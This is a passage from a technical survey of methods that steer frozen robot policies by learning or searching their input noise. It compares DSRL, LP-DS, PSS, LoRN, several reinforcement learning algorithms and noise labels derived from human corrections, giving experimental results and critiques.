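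Noise of the right length can still be a poor input. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), which searches for a single good noise vector instead of training an actor, criticizes DSRL's repeated noise for removing all variation over time within the chunk. The NVIDIA team measured the effect at the start of training. On a task with a package of cream cheese, π0 succeeded 29 percent of the time with ordinary noise but only 5 percent with noise from an untrained DSRL actor. On a task in which one arm passes a cube to another, success fell from 71 to 22 percent. DSRL later reached over 98 percent on both tasks, so the repetition hurt early performance but didn't prevent a good final result.

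### A box around the noise

DSRL keeps the noise within a box whose size is set by the bound $b_{\mathcal{W}}$. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that bounds from 1 to 3 generally worked for online learning. They used 1.5 on most simulated tasks, but 1 on the two-armed Transport task and 2.5 on Walker2D. On the real WidowX arm, they used 2 for moving the mushroom and closing the drawer, and 1.5 for stacking.

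The box is simple to apply, but it hardly limits the length of the whole vector, which can be anything from 0 to $b_{\mathcal{W}}\sqrt{d}$. A bound of 1.5 therefore allows lengths up to 1.5 times the typical norm. In high dimensions, nearly all of the box's volume contains vectors with lengths close to $b_{\mathcal{W}}/\sqrt{3}$ times the typical norm. For a bound of 1.5, that is 0.87 times the typical norm, which is already too short for Cosmos3-Edge.

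Zero is the most likely value of each Gaussian entry, but a long vector whose entries are all close to zero essentially never occurs in the base policy's training. Such a vector is easy to produce by accident. A SAC actor usually outputs $b_{\mathcal{W}}\tanh(x)$ with $x$ drawn from a Gaussian. Early in the actor's training, the mean of $x$ is still near zero, so testing the actor at its mean gives the base policy almost no noise.

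When the NVIDIA team applied DSRL's way of choosing noise to the video noise of Cosmos3-Edge, the vectors had only 0.003 times the typical norm and the robot never succeeded. The vectors were probably this short because the actor's output was bounded. In the team's control experiments, the actor produced 32 numbers between −1 and 1, which have a length of at most 5.7, and a length-preserving projection spread them over the full vector, whose typical norm is 712. The robot also never succeeded when the team multiplied by a constant chosen to give the right length at the start, because the length of the actor's output changed during training.

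These problems matter less for small policies. The length of an ordinary noise vector with 28 entries varies a good deal, and the small diffusion policy that the NVIDIA team tested did best with noise vectors shorter than is typical.

### A penalty on the shift

Simsir and Oguz limit how far the actor moves the noise from an ordinary sample. Their method, Lagrangian perturbation diffusion steering (LP-DS), draws Gaussian noise and adds a learned shift:

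$$w = \varepsilon + \Delta_\theta(s, \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

When the shift is zero, the robot behaves exactly like the base policy, and training starts with a shift close to zero. The network that computes the shift also receives the sample $\varepsilon$, so it can move different samples in different directions.

LP-DS uses the same two kinds of critic as DSRL-NA. It trains the shift to increase the noise critic's value while keeping the average squared shift below a target $\delta$:

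$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\mathcal{W}}(s, \varepsilon + \Delta_\theta(s, \varepsilon))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta_\theta(s, \varepsilon)\|^2 \le \delta.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns the limit into a price. The actor maximizes $Q^{\mathcal{W}} - \lambda\left(\|\Delta_\theta\|^2 - \delta\right)$ on average, and after each of its updates the multiplier changes with step size $\eta$:

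$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\left(\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta_\theta\|^2 - \delta\right)\right).$$

The penalty weight rises when the shifts in the noise are too large on average and falls when they are small. An engineer can therefore limit the average shift directly instead of guessing a weight, which would depend on the scale of the rewards. Because the limit applies to an average, a few situations can still get very large shifts.

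The squared shift stands in for the KL divergence from the standard Gaussian. If the shift is the same for every sample, the divergence is exactly $\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2$. Suppose instead that the shift varies smoothly with the sample, with a matrix of derivatives $J = \partial\Delta/\partial\varepsilon$, and that no two samples end up at the same point. The divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr} J - \ln\left|\det(I + J)\right|\right].$$

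Simsir and Oguz use only the first term, which is accurate when $J$ is small. But the second term grows when the network pulls all samples toward one point. For example, the shift $\Delta = -0.59\,\varepsilon$ has a mean square of 0.35 per entry, so the approximation gives 0.175 nats per entry. The true divergence is 0.48 nats per entry, because the standard deviation of the noise has shrunk to 0.41. The penalty therefore does less to prevent the samples from becoming too similar than to prevent the noise from moving away.

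### What a target of 0.35 means

Simsir and Oguz use a target of $\delta = 0.35$ for most tasks. How strict this is depends on how the shift is added up. Their equations use the squared length of the shift, which is a sum over all entries. On this reading, the target allows only about 0.175 nats for the entire noise vector. A policy that succeeds in 1 of 100 attempts could then succeed in at most about 11 of 100.

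The NVIDIA team reports that the released code averages the squared shift over the entries instead. For a Robomimic policy with 28 entries, a target of 0.35 per entry adds up to 9.8, or about 4.9 nats, which is enough to choose the one-in-100 option every time. When the team adapted this version to π0, repeating a shift of 32 numbers over 50 steps, the total came to 560, or about 280 nats. The released LP-DS code therefore constrains the noise much more loosely than the method's equations suggest, and the published results presumably come from that code.

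Neither version is better everywhere. The NVIDIA team tested both on two simulated tasks, using the same training procedure for π0.5. The summed target of 0.35 gave success rates of 39.8 percent at loading a dishwasher and 18.9 percent at packing a container, compared with 13.4 and 3.6 percent for the averaged target. A researcher who copies the 0.35 has to check whether it is for the summed or averaged version.

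### How well LP-DS works

Simsir and Oguz removed the parts of LP-DS one at a time on a task where a simulated hand turns a pen. Removing only the hard bound on the noise, which LP-DS keeps from DSRL, did little harm. Removing only the penalty made learning less stable and lowered success, and removing both gave the worst results. The penalty therefore mattered more than the bound on this task, and it also preserved more variety in the robot's actions. On Walker2D, adding the learned shift to the finished action instead of the noise gave only a small improvement.

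The exact target doesn't seem to matter much. In a sweep over four environments, values above 0.1 generally worked well, and results for 0.35, 0.5 and 0.66 were similar.

In the main comparison, with six seeds, LP-DS did better than DSRL and three other methods on most tasks. On Walker2D, its return was about 5,000, versus about 4,000 for the next-best method. In the NVIDIA team's comparison on twelve tasks, however, LP-DS beat DSRL on nine early in training but trailed it on nine at the end. On one π0 task with a black bowl, LP-DS finished at 64.5 percent and DSRL at 93.8 percent. The team was promoting its own method and had to adapt LP-DS to the large policies, so the final scores may understate how well LP-DS can work with them. Still, a shift that stays close to ordinary noise would be expected to help most early in training.

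Simsir and Oguz also tested LP-DS on a physical Franka arm. They trained the shift in a simulated copy of each task and used it on the robot without further training. The steered policy picked up and placed a cube in 33 of 40 attempts, compared with 18 of 40 for the base policy, with five attempts from each of eight starting positions. At one position, the base policy failed all five times and the steered policy succeeded three times. The steered policy hung a mug on a holder in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 of 20 for the base policy.

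Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the cube's about 0.1 percent of the time, and one as large as the mug's about 8 percent of the time. DSRL was not tested on a physical robot, so these results are stronger evidence for noise steering in general than for the penalty.

### Steering only the sensitive directions

Another way to keep the noise ordinary is to let the actor control only part of it. Ni, Zhao and Song (2026), in *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies*, first measure which changes in the noise have the largest effect on the action. The method, PSS for short, collects $n$ situations from the base policy, draws a noise vector $w_j$ in each and changes its entries one at a time by a small amount $h$. For entry $i$, with $e_i$ the vector that has a 1 there and zeros elsewhere, the effect on the action is

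$$g_{j,i} = \frac{f(o_j, w_j + h\,e_i) - f(o_j, w_j)}{h}.$$

These effects are the columns of a matrix $G_j$. The eigenvectors of the average $C = \frac1n\sum_j G_j^{\top} G_j$ with the largest eigenvalues are the noise directions to which the action responds most. PSS puts the first $k$ of them into a matrix $V_k$ and the rest into $V_\perp$. The actor chooses $k$ numbers $z$, and fresh Gaussian noise fills the other directions:

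$$w = V_k z + V_\perp \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

On three Robomimic tasks, 8 of 28 directions accounted for at least 97.9 percent of the measured response in diffusion policies and 84.2 to 98.1 percent in flow policies. If all directions mattered equally, 8 would account for 28.6 percent.

Random noise in the other 20 directions also keeps the noise vector's length close to typical. If the actor's eight numbers stay within ±1.5, the root-mean-square length is always between 0.85 and 1.16 times the typical norm. But as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, only the random part is guaranteed to look like training noise. In the directions that affect the action most, the noise can be as unusual as the actor's bounds allow.

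PSS had a higher final success rate than SAC on the full noise in five of six simulated comparisons and tied in the sixth. With a flow policy on Can, PSS finished at 91.4 percent and SAC at 30.2 percent, because the SAC run got much worse late in training. In a separate test on Square with a diffusion policy, controlling the eight most sensitive directions gave a success rate of 83.8 percent, compared with 34.6 percent for eight random directions and 49.8 percent for the eight least sensitive.

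These comparisons are weak because each result comes from a single seed. Oddly, the least sensitive directions beat random ones, and success fell from 83.8 to 12.9 percent when the number of controlled directions rose from 8 to 16. The comparison also used the less efficient version of DSRL, which scored 71.6 percent on Square, whereas DSRL-NA averaged 97.3 percent over five seeds in the NVIDIA team's tests.

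On a humanoid robot that had to put a screwdriver on a plate, successes rose from 2 to 6 out of 10 trials with PSS. If PSS had no effect, a gap that large would still occur about 17 percent of the time. The experiment included no other steering method.

The measurement needs $n(d+1)$ runs of the base policy for $n$ situations and $d$ noise entries. With 64 situations, that is 1,856 runs for a policy with 28 noise entries. π0 needs about 102,000 runs, which would take nearly three hours at a tenth of a second each. The video noise of Cosmos3-Edge would need more than 32 million.

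### A fixed length and a free direction

The NVIDIA team's method, LoRN, avoids this measurement by choosing the subspace at random. A computer draws a matrix $P$ with $d$ rows and $r$ perpendicular columns of length 1, and keeps it for the whole of training. The actor outputs $r$ numbers $u$, and the method turns them into a direction $v = Pu/\|u\|$ in the full noise space. It then mixes this direction with fresh Gaussian noise:

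$$w = \sqrt{1 - s^2}\;\varepsilon + s\sqrt{d}\;v, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The steering strength $s$ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the noise is an ordinary sample, and at 1 the actor alone determines it. The strength grows with the length of $u$ up to a cap that the engineer sets.

To find the expected squared length, expand the square:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w\|^2 = (1 - s^2)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2 + s^2 d\,\|v\|^2 + 2s\sqrt{(1 - s^2)\,d}\;\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\cdot v].$$

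The first term is $(1 - s^2)d$, and the second is $s^2 d$ because $v$ has length 1. The last is zero because the fresh noise has mean zero and doesn't depend on the actor's output. The sum is therefore $d$, whatever the actor outputs.

Individual samples also stay close to this value. The variance of $\|w\|^2/d$ is $2(1 - s^4)/d$, which never exceeds the $2/d$ of ordinary Gaussian noise. The proof requires fresh noise at every decision, so it doesn't strictly apply to NVIDIA's DreamZero experiments, which reused one fixed sample.

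For Cosmos3-Edge, 32 numbers were enough to steer 506,880 noise entries. The success rate for putting a mustard bottle in a bin rose from 41.0 percent with 4 numbers to 56.7 percent with 16, and barely changed after that. On a harder task, putting a marker in a mug, the rate rose from 32.6 percent with 16 numbers to 43.3 percent with 32. The team derived a bound on how often a random subspace contains no helpful noise.

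Several random matrices worked, but an actor works well only with the one it was trained with. Replacing a trained actor's matrix reduced success on the mustard task from 57.9 percent to 29.2 percent with one new matrix and 35.8 percent with another. Engineers therefore have to store the matrix, or the random seed that generates it, with the actor.

The matrix that best preserves a policy's initial success is not always the best one for training. With π0, a random matrix almost preserved the base policy's initial success even at full strength, succeeding 28.6 percent of the time on the cream cheese task and 69 percent on the cube task. But a matrix that repeats its pattern across the chunk, as DSRL does, gave better results after training. At a strength of 0.5, it led by 21 points on the cream cheese task and 18 on the cube task.

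### Video noise or action noise

Because a world-action model generates video and actions together, changing the video noise also changes the actions. The NVIDIA team compared the two inputs with a probe that needs no rewards:

1. Generate an action chunk for a fixed observation.
2. Redraw only the video noise and measure the root-mean-square change in the actions.
3. Go back to the original noise, redraw only the action noise and measure the change again.
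4. Average both over several observations and draws, and steer the noise with the larger effect.

In Cosmos3-Edge, redrawing the video noise changed the actions 6.1 times as much as redrawing the action noise did. The ratio was 5.5 in DreamZero-14B and 3.3 in the smaller DreamZero-5B.

The team then trained actors on ten combinations of model and task, all in simulation. Average success was 43.0 percent for the base policies, 50.1 percent with DSRL on the action noise, 47.2 percent with LoRN on the action noise and 69.2 percent with LoRN on the video noise. Most of LoRN's gain therefore came from steering the video noise, which its construction made possible.

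Part of steering's measured improvement on DreamZero-14B may come from the choice of baseline. The released model uses the same noise sample every time, and the team used it that way as the baseline. Drawing fresh video noise at every decision raised the unsteered policy's success rate on the mustard task from 65.8 to 77.5 percent, while steering reached 84.2 percent. On the other three tasks, steering still beat fresh noise by at least 28 percentage points.

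The noise with the larger effect on the actions isn't always the better one to steer. When the team probed DreamZero-5B on a moka pot task, the video noise had the larger effect. But on that same task, steering the video noise gave 48.4 percent, below the base policy's 56.0, while DSRL on the action noise reached 68.9.

Training was also long, taking 200,000 to 1.5 million simulated robot steps, whereas DSRL took roughly 10,000 steps with π0 on a real arm. Actors trained in simulation later helped on a physical robot, but those experiments used action noise and other base policies.

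### Comparing the steering rules

To test whether the length of the noise matters, the NVIDIA team trained actors on Cosmos3-Edge with different rules and the same random matrix. For the same actor output and random sample, the added-shift rule in the table gives LoRN's noise divided by $\sqrt{1 - s^2}$, so the two differ only in length. Success rates are percentages, averaged over three seeds with 240 episodes each.

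| Steering rule | Length relative to typical norm | Mustard | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 25.8 | 3.3 |
| LoRN, strength up to 0.3 | 1 | 26.5 | 6.2 |
| Added shift, strength up to 0.3 | 1.05 | 22.8 | 3.2 |
| LoRN, strength up to 0.9 | 1 | 46.4 | 36.9 |
| Added shift, strength up to 0.9 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRN, strength up to 1 | 1 | 58.3 | 43.3 |
| Shift as in LP-DS, target 0.03 per direction | 1.03 | 25.4 | 4.7 |
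| Shift as in LP-DS, target 0.10 per direction | 1.05 | 20.7 | 1.4 |
| LoRN, strength fixed at 0.008 | 1 | 25.2 | 4.0 |

Strong steering worked only when the noise kept the right length. But the last row shows that the right length isn't enough, since an actor with almost no influence on the noise can't improve anything. That row was meant to represent PSS, because 0.008 is the share of control an actor would have if it steered only 32 of 506,880 equally important directions. But it leaves out the search for sensitive directions, which is the main point of PSS, so it is weak evidence of how well PSS would work. The LP-DS rows also use simplified versions of the method.

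The comparison also separates the effect of length from that of KL divergence. For a given actor output, LoRN's noise has a divergence of $-\tfrac{d}{2}\ln(1 - s^2)$ from the standard Gaussian. In the best runs, with a strength of about 0.98, this is roughly 820,000 nats. The added shift that failed completely on the mustard task had a divergence of only about 520,000 nats. LoRN is therefore hardly a density constraint. It preserves the noise's length, the property Cosmos3-Edge is most sensitive to, but otherwise lets the actor move very far from what the base policy usually does.

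Smaller models were less sensitive to overly long noise. On seven tasks with π0 and Robomimic policies, an added shift that made the noise 15 percent too long performed as well as LoRN. At 51 percent, it still matched LoRN on five of the tasks, but at 129 percent it performed worse than the base policy on all seven.

### Choosing a limit by model size

| Base policy | Noise entries | Reasonable first choice |
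|---|---|---|
| Small diffusion or flow policy | Tens | DSRL-NA with a noise bound of 1.5 |
| VLA | About 400 to 1,600 | Repeated noise with a bound of 1 to 2, or LoRN with 16 to 32 numbers |
| World-action model | 25,000 to 500,000 | LoRN with 32 numbers, on the input that the probe favors |

For small policies, the box is usually good enough. In NVIDIA's tests on Lift, Can and Square, DSRL, LP-DS and LoRN all finished with success rates between 96 and 100 percent. LP-DS and LoRN mainly learned faster than DSRL. On Square, average success over the first million steps was 59.6 percent with DSRL, 69.2 percent with LP-DS and 79.6 percent with LoRN. PSS is practical at this size, but the evidence for it is more limited.

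With VLAs, the choice depends on the model. On π0, LoRN finished within three points of DSRL on every task, using a repeated pattern, 16 numbers and a strength of up to 0.5. On π0.5, using a random matrix, 32 numbers and a strength of up to 1, LoRN reached 69.5 percent at loading the dishwasher, compared with 49.6 for DSRL. At packing the container, DSRL fell from the base policy's 13.3 percent to 2.8, while LoRN reached 22.6.

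For a world-action model, the first step is to measure which noise lengths it tolerates. If the range is as narrow as Cosmos3-Edge's, a box cannot be used to bound the video noise.

### What to log during training

An engineer can detect most of these failures early from a few numbers:

- **Length of the noise**, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The lowest and highest values matter as well as the average, and all of them should lie within the band measured for the base policy.
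- **Entries close to the bound.** In the bead experiment, the average entry looked harmless while the largest was almost at the limit.
- **Mean and spread of the actor's noise**, compared with the standard Gaussian and not with the previous version of the actor. If each of 100 updates moves the mean by 0.1 in the same direction, each one costs only 0.005 nats relative to the last, but the total divergence from the Gaussian is 50 nats.
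- **Critic values.** A value above the highest possible return is a clear sign of overestimation. So is much greater disagreement between the critics on the actor's noise than on stored noise.
- **Success before the first update.** If an untrained actor does much worse than the base policy, the form of the noise is already causing harm.
- **The strength of the constraint**: the multiplier and average squared shift for LP-DS, including whether the target is a sum or an average, and the steering strength for LoRN.
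- **Emergency stops, unplanned contacts and human interventions**, counted per attempt for both the base policy and the steered one. Without both counts, nobody can tell whether steering made the robot more dangerous.

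## Choosing the learning rule and the source of feedback

Soft actor-critic is one of several algorithms that can train the noise actor from the same rewards. A person who corrects the robot can replace much of the trial and error. Sometimes a single noise vector, found by search and used in every situation, is enough. The best choice depends mainly on how many attempts the robot can make and who is available to judge or correct them.

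### Three ways to learn from rewards

Lu and colleagues trained noise actors with three algorithms. All three use a Gaussian actor and leave the VLA frozen, but they learn from the robot's attempts differently.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes a noise vector more likely if it led to a better result than expected, and less likely if the result was worse. The size of the difference is the advantage $\hat A$, and a separate value network supplies the expectation. The actor maximizes

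$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\ell_\phi \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\ell_\phi, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right], \qquad \ell_\phi = \frac{\pi_\phi(w \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(w \mid s)}.$$

With PPO's clipping parameter set to $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good noise vector's probability by more than 20 percent in one round does not improve the actor's objective any further. PPO needs the probability of each choice, which is easy to calculate for a Gaussian noise actor. The drawback of PPO is that it discards its data after every round.

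SAC, with the same actor objective as in DSRL-SAC, keeps all its data, and its critics can estimate the value of noise that the robot has never tried. This lets SAC learn more from each attempt, but it also exposes the actor to the critics' errors.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is closer to imitation. It trains the actor to reproduce the noise from the robot's own successful attempts, giving more weight to successes that the value network did not expect:

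$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,\min\left(e^{\hat A/\beta},\, c\right)\ln \pi_\phi(w \mid s)\right].$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $c$ caps the weight of any one choice. With $\beta = 0.5$, noise with an advantage of 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as noise with an advantage of 0. If no attempt has succeeded, the actor has nothing to imitate and doesn't change.

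AWR updates its actor without evaluating a critic on untried noise, so overestimates far from the data can't pull the actor toward them. Without the filter for successes and the cap, the weights give the noise distribution that maximizes the average advantage minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the noise already tried. AWR therefore has its own density constraint, but it is relative to the stored noise, which can move away from the standard Gaussian as the actor's choices fill the buffer.

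In simulation, this movement was modest. After 60 rounds, the average standard deviation of the actor's noise had fallen from 1 to about 0.95 with π0.5 and 0.80 with SmolVLA. But the actor's mean hadn't settled. With the π0.5 policy trained on one demonstration per task, the mean was still moving at least as fast in the last ten rounds as in the first five.

### Which algorithm wins in simulation

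Lu and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, using either one demonstration per task or all 379 available demonstrations. They then trained one noise actor for all ten tasks. SAC produced the highest success rate in all four cases, though PPO tied with it on SmolVLA with all demonstrations. With one demonstration per task, SAC raised the success rate from 24.4 to 77.0 percent for SmolVLA and from 40.4 to 71.2 percent for π0.5. With all demonstrations, SmolVLA reached 95.8 percent and π0.5 reached 99.8 percent.

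For two of the four base policies, the team also retrained the part of the VLA that generates actions and tested RLT, the method from Physical Intelligence that edits finished actions. The last column shows how long the weight updates took after each batch of attempts, averaged over the two models.

| Method | SmolVLA, all demonstrations | π0.5, one per task | Average | Update time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
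| Base policy | 50.6% | 40.4% | 45.5% | – |
| AWR on the action generator | 93.0% | 65.8% | 79.4% | 210.2 s |
| RLT (residual correction) | 94.2% | 67.8% | 81.0% | 111.6 s |
| AWR on the noise | 94.2% | 64.0% | 79.1% | 1.09 s |
| PPO on the noise | 95.8% | 67.4% | 81.6% | 2.34 s |
| SAC on the noise | 95.8% | 71.2% | 83.5% | 9.93 s |

Each success rate is the highest of 60 evaluations, one after each round of training. An evaluation of 500 episodes has a standard error of about two percentage points, so picking the highest of 60 can add several points to a score. This affects every trained method, but it makes differences of two or three points hard to interpret, especially with a single random seed. The evaluations also used the same starting states as training. The table is good evidence that steering can match retraining with far less computation, but weak evidence for the exact ranking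 of the methods.

The update times don't include the time spent running episodes. Each round used 4,000 simulated episodes, for a total of 240,000 over the whole run. On a physical robot, collecting even a small fraction of those episodes would take much longer than any of the updates.

A second benchmark, RoboTwin, gives a cleaner comparison because the test scenes were not used in training. The base policy, a SmolVLA, succeeded 31.5 percent of the time on the easier version of eight two-armed tasks. After 30 rounds, SAC raised the success rate to 84.3 percent, AWR to 73.5 percent and PPO to 70.5 percent. On the harder version, where the base policy succeeded 32.8 percent of the time, SAC was again best at 77.3 percent, but PPO came second at 69.3 percent and AWR third at 65.0 percent.

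SAC's lead depends on having plenty of data. With eight attempts per training scene, it reached 80.8 percent on the easier tasks after 20 rounds, compared with 72.3 percent for PPO and 68.8 percent for AWR. With one attempt per scene, SAC and AWR were practically tied at 60.3 and 61.0 percent, and PPO reached 55.5 percent. More updates on the same data don't always help. Raising PPO's updates from twice to eight times the baseline cut its success rate from 72.3 to 50.5 percent.

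AWR is also the easiest of the three to set up. When Lu and colleagues removed both the noise limit and all balancing of the training data, SAC's best score with SmolVLA on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.4 percent to 0, while AWR's rose from 87.2 to 90.2 percent.

### The same choice on a real robot

Lu and colleagues dropped SAC after the arm touched the table in the bead experiment, and they used AWR for their main real-robot comparison. So nobody has compared the two algorithms on these physical tasks, and the case for AWR rests on its behavior in simulation and that one incident with SAC.

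The robot had to stack cups, catch a toy fish with a rod, insert four pieces in order, and arrange 16 colored beads as the Microsoft logo. Each task had its own π0.5 policy, fine-tuned on 20 to 35 demonstrations. Over 40 test attempts per task, AWR on the noise raised average success from 37.5 to 71.3 percent, compared with 70.0 percent for RLT and 58.8 percent for retraining the action generator. AWR beat RLT by only two successes in 160 attempts, but it needed 1.5 minutes of training per task, compared with 23 for RLT and 52 for retraining.

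Lu and colleagues recommend SAC for simulation, where attempts and computation are plentiful, and AWR for physical robots, where each batch of attempts is small. They found PPO competitive when it gets many fresh attempts. AWR has very few successes to imitate when a robot succeeds in only 5 percent of attempts. The bead policy started at that rate, and AWR raised it to only 35 percent.

### Turning a correction into noise

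A person who sees the robot about to fail can take over and show it the right movement. This provides a corrected action, but a noise actor needs a noise vector to learn from. One could train the actor to reproduce the corrected action by computing gradients back through the base policy, but noise steering was meant to avoid that computation. Three methods from 2026 instead run the flow backward to find the noise that would have produced the correction.

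Going backward through the policy's $K$ steps, the computer knows each step's result $x_{k+1}$ and has to find its starting point $x_k$, which appears on both sides of the equation

$$x_k = x_{k+1} - \frac{1}{K}\,v_\theta(o, x_k, t_k).$$

*UniSteer* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solve the equation for $x_k$ by repeated guessing. The computer takes $x_{k+1}$ as its first guess and puts each guess into the right-hand side to get the next one. The guesses converge if the Lipschitz constant of the velocity field is below $K$. *FlowDAgger* uses five guesses per backward step and *UniSteer* uses 16. After $K$ backward steps from the corrected action, the computer has a noise label $w^*$, which the actor can learn to output in that situation by ordinary supervised learning.

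*Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced flow reversal steering, which evaluates the velocity only once per step, at the point already known. This is less accurate and biases the errors in one direction.

Suppose the demonstrated actions cluster around 0, and the velocity is always $-2x$. Each of ten forward steps then shrinks the vector by a fifth, so noise $w$ becomes the action $0.107w$. For a correction of 0.5, the exact noise label is 4.66. Reversal with one evaluation per step gives 3.10, which the policy turns into the action 0.33. The robot moves in the direction of the correction, but its action is about a third too small, which leaves it closer to what the demonstrators usually did.

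That pull is harmful when the correction is precise. Murray and colleagues inverted 29 action chunks from an expert on a simulated assembly task with both methods. The mean squared error was 0.033 with one evaluation per step and 0.0017 with five guesses. An actor trained on the less accurate labels succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the base policy and 87 percent for an actor trained on the more accurate labels.

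The policy's pull toward its usual behavior is useful when the feedback is only a rough hint. Tang and colleagues let a person or a vision-language model give only a direction for the gripper, such as forward or down. Their method turns the hint into a straight movement, runs the policy in reverse to convert that movement into noise, and then runs the policy forward from the noise. The resulting movement resembles something the policy would do anyway, such as reaching for a bowl that lies in that direction.

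### When the correction is far from anything the policy does

An exact flow has a noise vector for every action, so even a very unusual correction has a label, but that label is unusual too. In the example above, a standard Gaussian draw would exceed 4.66 less than twice in a million draws. An actor trained on such labels learns to output noise that was very rare in the base policy's training.

Tang and colleagues saw this pattern with a π0.5 model. They inverted the model's own actions and then actions from tasks it had not been trained on. The unfamiliar actions gave longer noise vectors, and the policy reproduced them less accurately. More integration steps improved accuracy but made the noise vectors even longer.

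Inversion doesn't search for the closest action the base policy can represent, so Murray and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that it recovers the closest behavior. If the velocity field is too steep, the guesses may not converge. UniSteer's errors suggest that a minority of corrections stay poorly reproduced even with more guesses. With 16 guesses per step, the median squared error was 0.0001 but the mean was 0.002, and doubling the number of guesses reduced the mean by less than 1 percent. Engineers can catch these corrections before training by running each label forward through the policy and checking both the error and the length of the noise.

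Excellent corrections can help much less when they are reproduced poorly. Tang and colleagues took hints from an expert, a second π0.5 policy that succeeded at 93.9 percent of the LIBERO-90 tasks. The expert supplied full action chunks, but after flow reversal they raised the base policy's success only from 30.8 to 50 percent.

### What human corrections achieve

UniSteer combines human corrections with reinforcement learning. When a person takes over, the corrected transition goes into one buffer for supervised learning and another for the critic. In each round, the noise actor first learns to imitate the noise labels, then learns from rewards.

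Lu, Qin and colleagues tested UniSteer on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon, stack blocks, insert a square piece and fold a towel. Average success rose from 20 to 90 percent in an average of 66 minutes per task. In the same time, DSRL reached 55 percent and DAgger, which retrains the policy on human corrections, reached 60 percent. UniSteer used about one full human demonstration per round, plus some attempts in which a person took over partway, while DAgger used eight full demonstrations.

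The methods differed most at object positions missing from the original demonstrations, where UniSteer succeeded in all 12 tests, DAgger in 8, DSRL in 1 and the base policy in none. This shows how a few human corrections can help where a robot exploring by itself would rarely succeed. The robot didn't necessarily generalize, though, because the corrections made during training may have covered some of those positions.

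Both kinds of feedback contributed. On two of the tasks, supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning reached 95 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for supervised learning alone and 60 percent for reinforcement learning alone. Reversing the order gave 80 percent, perhaps because supervised learning overwrote what the actor had learned from rewards.

FlowDAgger trains its actor without reinforcement learning. Half of each training batch comes from inverted corrections and half from the noise the robot used in its own successful attempts, which keeps the actor from overfitting to a few corrected moments. The method needs no reward function, but someone still has to mark which attempts succeeded.

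On eight real tasks with one or two arms, Murray and colleagues collected only 5 to 20 episodes with corrections. Average success rose from 48 to 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for retraining the whole policy on demonstrations. Success at packing a toolbox rose from 13 to 80 percent with ten episodes. On 12 simulated tasks with π0.5 and 50 attempts each, FlowDAgger raised average success from 53 to 78 percent, while DSRL reached 55 percent. This is not a fair test of the algorithms, because DSRL received only a success or failure signal for each attempt, while FlowDAgger received corrections showing what to do. It is still a realistic comparison for a team that has 50 attempts and a skilled operator.

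The simulated experiments also tested whether freezing the weights protects other skills. After training each method on a hammer task, Murray and colleagues tested it on five other tasks, on which the base policy averaged 96 percent success. FlowDAgger averaged 88 percent, compared with 30 percent for DAgger with LoRA and 2 percent for full retraining. FlowDAgger's success on the pushing task still fell from 96 to 56 percent, because the noise actor was choosing the noise in situations it had not been trained for. Switching the actor off restores the original policy exactly, which after retraining is possible only if the old weights were kept.

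Tang and colleagues needed even less detailed human input, with an operator pressing a direction key at most 40 times per episode. On six real tasks, ten successful episodes were enough to train a noise actor that raised average success by 60 percentage points. Training took less than a minute and used about 1 gigabyte of graphics memory. A small policy trained on the robot's actions from the same episodes failed completely. Tang and colleagues suggest that when the noise actor makes a mistake in an unfamiliar state, the base policy still turns its noise into a reasonable movement, so errors build up more slowly.

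Directions from a vision-language model helped less, raising average success on 62 hard LIBERO tasks from 4.5 to 11.1 percent. But a few successes can be enough to start reinforcement learning. On ten tasks where π0.5 almost always failed, plain DSRL ended at around 30 percent success. Adding a single successful steered episode to its data made it learn much faster and reach a higher final success rate.

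Human corrections also work with AWR. In a later comparison on cups, fish, insertion and beads, Lu and colleagues used UniSteer's procedure to invert human actions into latent noise, then added them to AWR's data. AWR with these corrections averaged 83.8 percent success, versus 73.8 for UniSteer and 66.3 for DAgger. Almost all of its lead over UniSteer came from the bead task, where it succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts and UniSteer in 8. On the other three tasks combined, it succeeded in 112 of 120 attempts and UniSteer in 110.

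### One noise vector for every situation

The simplest alternative has no noise actor. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* describes a search for one noise vector that the policy then uses at every decision. The robot still reacts to what it sees, because the observation changes even though the noise doesn't. For each candidate vector $w$, the robot makes $M$ attempts from different starting states, and the search keeps the vector with the highest average return:

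$$w^* = \arg\max_w \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R_m(w).$$

Random search draws the candidates from a standard Gaussian. The cross-entropy method is more sample-efficient. It tests a group of candidates, moves the mean and spread of the Gaussian toward the best of them, and draws again. Neither method needs gradients, a critic or repeated noise within the action chunk.

The best vector beat ordinary random noise in new test episodes on 46 of 51 simulated and real tasks. On a real Franka arm, the success rate rose from 80 to 98 percent for picking up a block, from 60 to 88 percent for assembling a piston, from 50 to 68 percent for picking up a banana, and from 40 to 100 percent for pushing a cup. Each search took 50 to 150 attempts. The cup result comes from only ten tests, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the banana task about one time in ten.

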